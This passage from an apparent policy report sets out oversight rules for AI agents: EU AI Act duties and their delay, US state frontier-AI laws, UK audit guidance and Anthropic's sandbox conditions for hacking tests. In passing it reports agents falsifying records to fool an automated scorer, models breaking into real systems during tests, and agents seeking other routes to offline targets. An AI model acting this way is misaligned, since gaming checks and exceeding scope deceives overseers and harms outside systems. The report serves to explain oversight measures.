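None of these duties requires a person to approve every action. Article 14 gives the recruiter the means to overrule a rejection, but the agent doesn't have to wait for the recruiter. It could send 300 rejections overnight without breaking these articles, as long as competent people could monitor it, stop it and reverse the results. Data protection law separately restricts important decisions made without human involvement, so the shop might still need to involve a person.

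Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act forbids deployers to act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26(10) requires a different approval when police search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need permission from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. If permission is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data connected with it.

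An approval gate makes sense here because a mistake could get the wrong person arrested, and a reviewer can compare the two faces. But two reviewers may not be enough, since police in the London study that Green cites readily accepted false matches.

### How the dates moved

The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU adopted its amendment on 8 July, published it on 24 July and brought it into force on 27 July. The new Article 113 delays the duties for those uses, which include the recruitment agent, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, it delays them by a year to 2 August 2028.

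The amendment did not change the wording of the central duties. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates with the same basic logging rule, and *Obligations of providers and deployers* from EduVerse has the same rule on competent overseers.

The European Union says it delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. It is reasonable not to make companies guess what a standard will require. But supporters of hard conditions can reply that a basic log doesn't need a finished standard, and that companies can now omit one for another 16 months without breaking the Act.

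Some high-risk systems could remain exempt after the delay ends, because the duties apply to systems already on the market when they begin only if the design later changes significantly. For example, a provider that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without adding logs. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

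The exemption may not cover agents for long, because suppliers often replace the underlying models. Somebody will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change of design, and providers will have a reason to argue that it doesn't.

The EU has also removed machinery from the products to which these duties apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including log-keeping, to the machinery law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

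### State laws for frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers above its computing threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company responds to incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

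Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. The law does not require developers to log a model's actions or have a person approve them. Human oversight appears in the definition of "catastrophic risk", towards which a cyberattack or theft by a model can count if the model acted without meaningful oversight.

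The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them from misleading people about whether they do, so a voluntary commitment to monitor agents becomes enforceable once it is published. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company may also promise less in the first place.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

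The published facts about the attack on Hugging Face don't include harm of that kind. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer during a hacking test, and it is debatable whether that qualifies.

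New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists its key provisions as safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures, so it too focuses on what developers publish and report. The deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They add that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. IRMI notes that the attorney general enforces the act and that private individuals can't sue under it.

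Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, imposes similar publication and reporting duties but also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audit requirement. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft.

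Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification, because earlier laws rely largely on documents that developers write about themselves. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also sets rules for audit access and for keeping and publishing the results. The audits could give developers a practical reason to keep logs. If a company promises in its framework to monitor its agents, an auditor will find it hard to confirm this without monitoring records.

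### Guidance that leaves the choice to professionals

Official guidance can be more specific about agents without making a particular control compulsory. The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) advises UK audit firms on using AI to help examine companies' accounts. It suggests fixed rules on which tools an agent may use, when it needs human authorisation, when it should escalate a problem and how it can fail safely. The person overseeing the agent may set its goal and then review its work only at chosen control points.

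The guidance leaves the amount of review to professional judgement. A firm may need less if the tool has performed consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. It may need more if auditors write their own prompts, because the firm can't test those in advance. A firm may also accept more errors from an AI tool if the whole procedure reduces the risk of a bad audit more than the alternatives would.

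The Financial Reporting Council also treats the approver as a possible source of error, because an auditor who doesn't understand the task or trusts the system too readily can let the system proceed when it should stop. A binding UK standard already requires firms to have quality management systems that give reasonable assurance about their work, so many firms certify a tool before anyone may use it on an audit. Testing is therefore a condition of use in those firms, although the guidance doesn't prescribe one test for every tool.

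That flexibility suits a profession with its own standards and training, but it would be less useful to the shop, whose manager has no professional standards to apply and may never have run an AI system. NIST's security catalogue likewise lets organisations choose whether a system shuts down when logging fails.

### Conditions that companies set for each other

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after its models broke into real systems during tests. By the end of August 2026 it had resumed the tests under a set of practices. It follows these practices itself and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

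The main condition is that tests should run by default in an isolated, hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers should verify this isolation before every evaluation. Such a check could have caught the open internet connection behind the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Before a series of tests, the model should also search the sandbox for weaknesses under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out.

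Each prompt must state the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. In the July incidents, that claim was false and may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. Testers should also confirm that each task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

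Anthropic asks for a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the test if the model goes outside the stated scope. Some tests need internet access, as AISI's did. If such a test involves an unreleased model, Anthropic will work with the testers to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside the scope.

These conditions are much more demanding than a duty to make logging possible, and Anthropic introduced them within weeks. But its announcement describes no independent check that testers comply and no penalty if they don't. The conditions don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic is preparing similar ones for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

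Ordinary customers can face conditions too. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule makes record-keeping a condition of using its most capable models. Some customers insist that their data not be retained, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. A shop could likewise refuse to buy an agent that can't export its logs or stop when logging fails, but a small shop may have to accept whatever a large supplier offers.

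### Who requires what

Under most of these arrangements, the company that must take the measure also does much of the checking. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent auditor.

| Measure | Who requires it | Of whom | From when | Who checks it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs and design for human oversight (Articles 12 and 14) | EU | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products | Usually the provider before sale, with outside assessors for some systems; authorities afterwards |
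| Keeping logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) | EU | Providers and deployers, for logs they control | Same dates | Authorities |
| Competent overseers with authority (Article 26(2)) | EU | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates | Authorities |
| Two people verify each biometric match (Article 14(5)) | EU | Deployers of remote biometric identification, with exceptions | 2 December 2027 | Authorities, with logs that identify the verifiers |
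| Published framework, release reports and incident reports | California | Frontier developers; the framework applies only to large ones | January 2026 | State officials review incident reports; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports | New York | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general enforces the law; a new state office can make rules |
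| Published framework, incident reports and yearly audit | Illinois | Frontier developers; the framework and audit apply only to large ones | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | An independent auditor; the attorney general enforces the law |
| Human control points and authorisation rules | Financial Reporting Council, as guidance only | UK audit firms | 2026 | The firm, often by certifying the tool |
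| Isolation, stated scope, live monitoring and a human alert | Anthropic | Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | August 2026 | Testers verify the isolation before each evaluation and monitor each run |
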